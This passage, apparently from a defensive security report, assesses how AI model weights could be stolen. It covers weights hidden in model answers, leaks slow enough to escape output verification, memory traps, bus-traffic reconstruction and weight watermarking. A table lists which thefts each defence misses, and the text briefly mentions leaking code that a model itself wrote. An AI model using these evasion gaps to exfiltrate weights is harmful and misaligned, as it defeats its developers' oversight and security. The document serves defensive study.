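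The running score can still miss a slow leak. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it didn't detect an attacker who knew the seed and hid 0.03 bits per token, at least within 250 answers. At that rate, the example server would leak about 1 MB a day. One server would need about 375 years to send 144 GB, but 1,000 compromised servers could send it in four and a half months. A single server could send a 32-byte encryption key in less than three seconds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that limiting leaks to such rates doesn't protect small secrets, so the keys for the stored weights shouldn't stay on the inference server after loading.

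The simulated attacks also needed the service to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens with each answer. Anthropic's API does not return these probabilities, and Google is phasing them out of its own. Removing them makes the hidden data harder to decode, though an attacker could still use a slower encoding that needs only the text.

For verification to work, the verification server and the logs must be outside the attacker's control, and the attacker must not be able to influence the seed or predict which answers the server will check. Many services speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions of this technique accept more than one possible token, which would leave more room for hidden data.

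### Thefts that each method detects

Memory traps detect the memory read, while verification detects a change in the model's answers. The table assumes that both systems work and that the attacker controls neither.

| Theft | Memory traps | Verification of answers |
|---|---|---|
| An unapproved program copies weights from guarded host memory and sends them over another connection | Detect the read | Misses it |
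| The approved serving program hides weights in its answers | Miss it | Detects it, unless the leak is slow enough |
| The copy engine moves weights to the host, and a program hides them in answers | Miss the transfer, though counters may show it | Detects it, unless the leak is slow enough |
| Someone takes the stored files and their key | Miss it | Misses it |
| A competitor trains a model on honest answers | Miss it | Misses it |
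| Someone records traffic on an unencrypted bus | Miss it | Misses it |

Verification is most useful against approved code that leaks weights, including code that a model wrote, because traps are weakest there. Traps help most when the thief doesn't send the weights out through the model's answers. They can also raise an alarm before any data leaves, whereas verification normally happens after the answer has been sent. A service could hold each answer until it passes the check and generate a new one if it fails, but it would have to check every answer and accept the delay.

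Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an attack on bus traffic that reconstructed a neural network exactly from recorded PCIe packets, without contact with the GPU or the serving software.

If a theft gets past both methods, the owner may still be able to trace the copy. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that makes tiny changes to a layer's weights to store 128 bits, which can record details such as the time of the copy and the server it came from. They recovered the watermark without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. An owner who found a stolen copy could look for missed heartbeats or unexplained alarms on that server around that time. The researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark, and heavy compression might also damage it.
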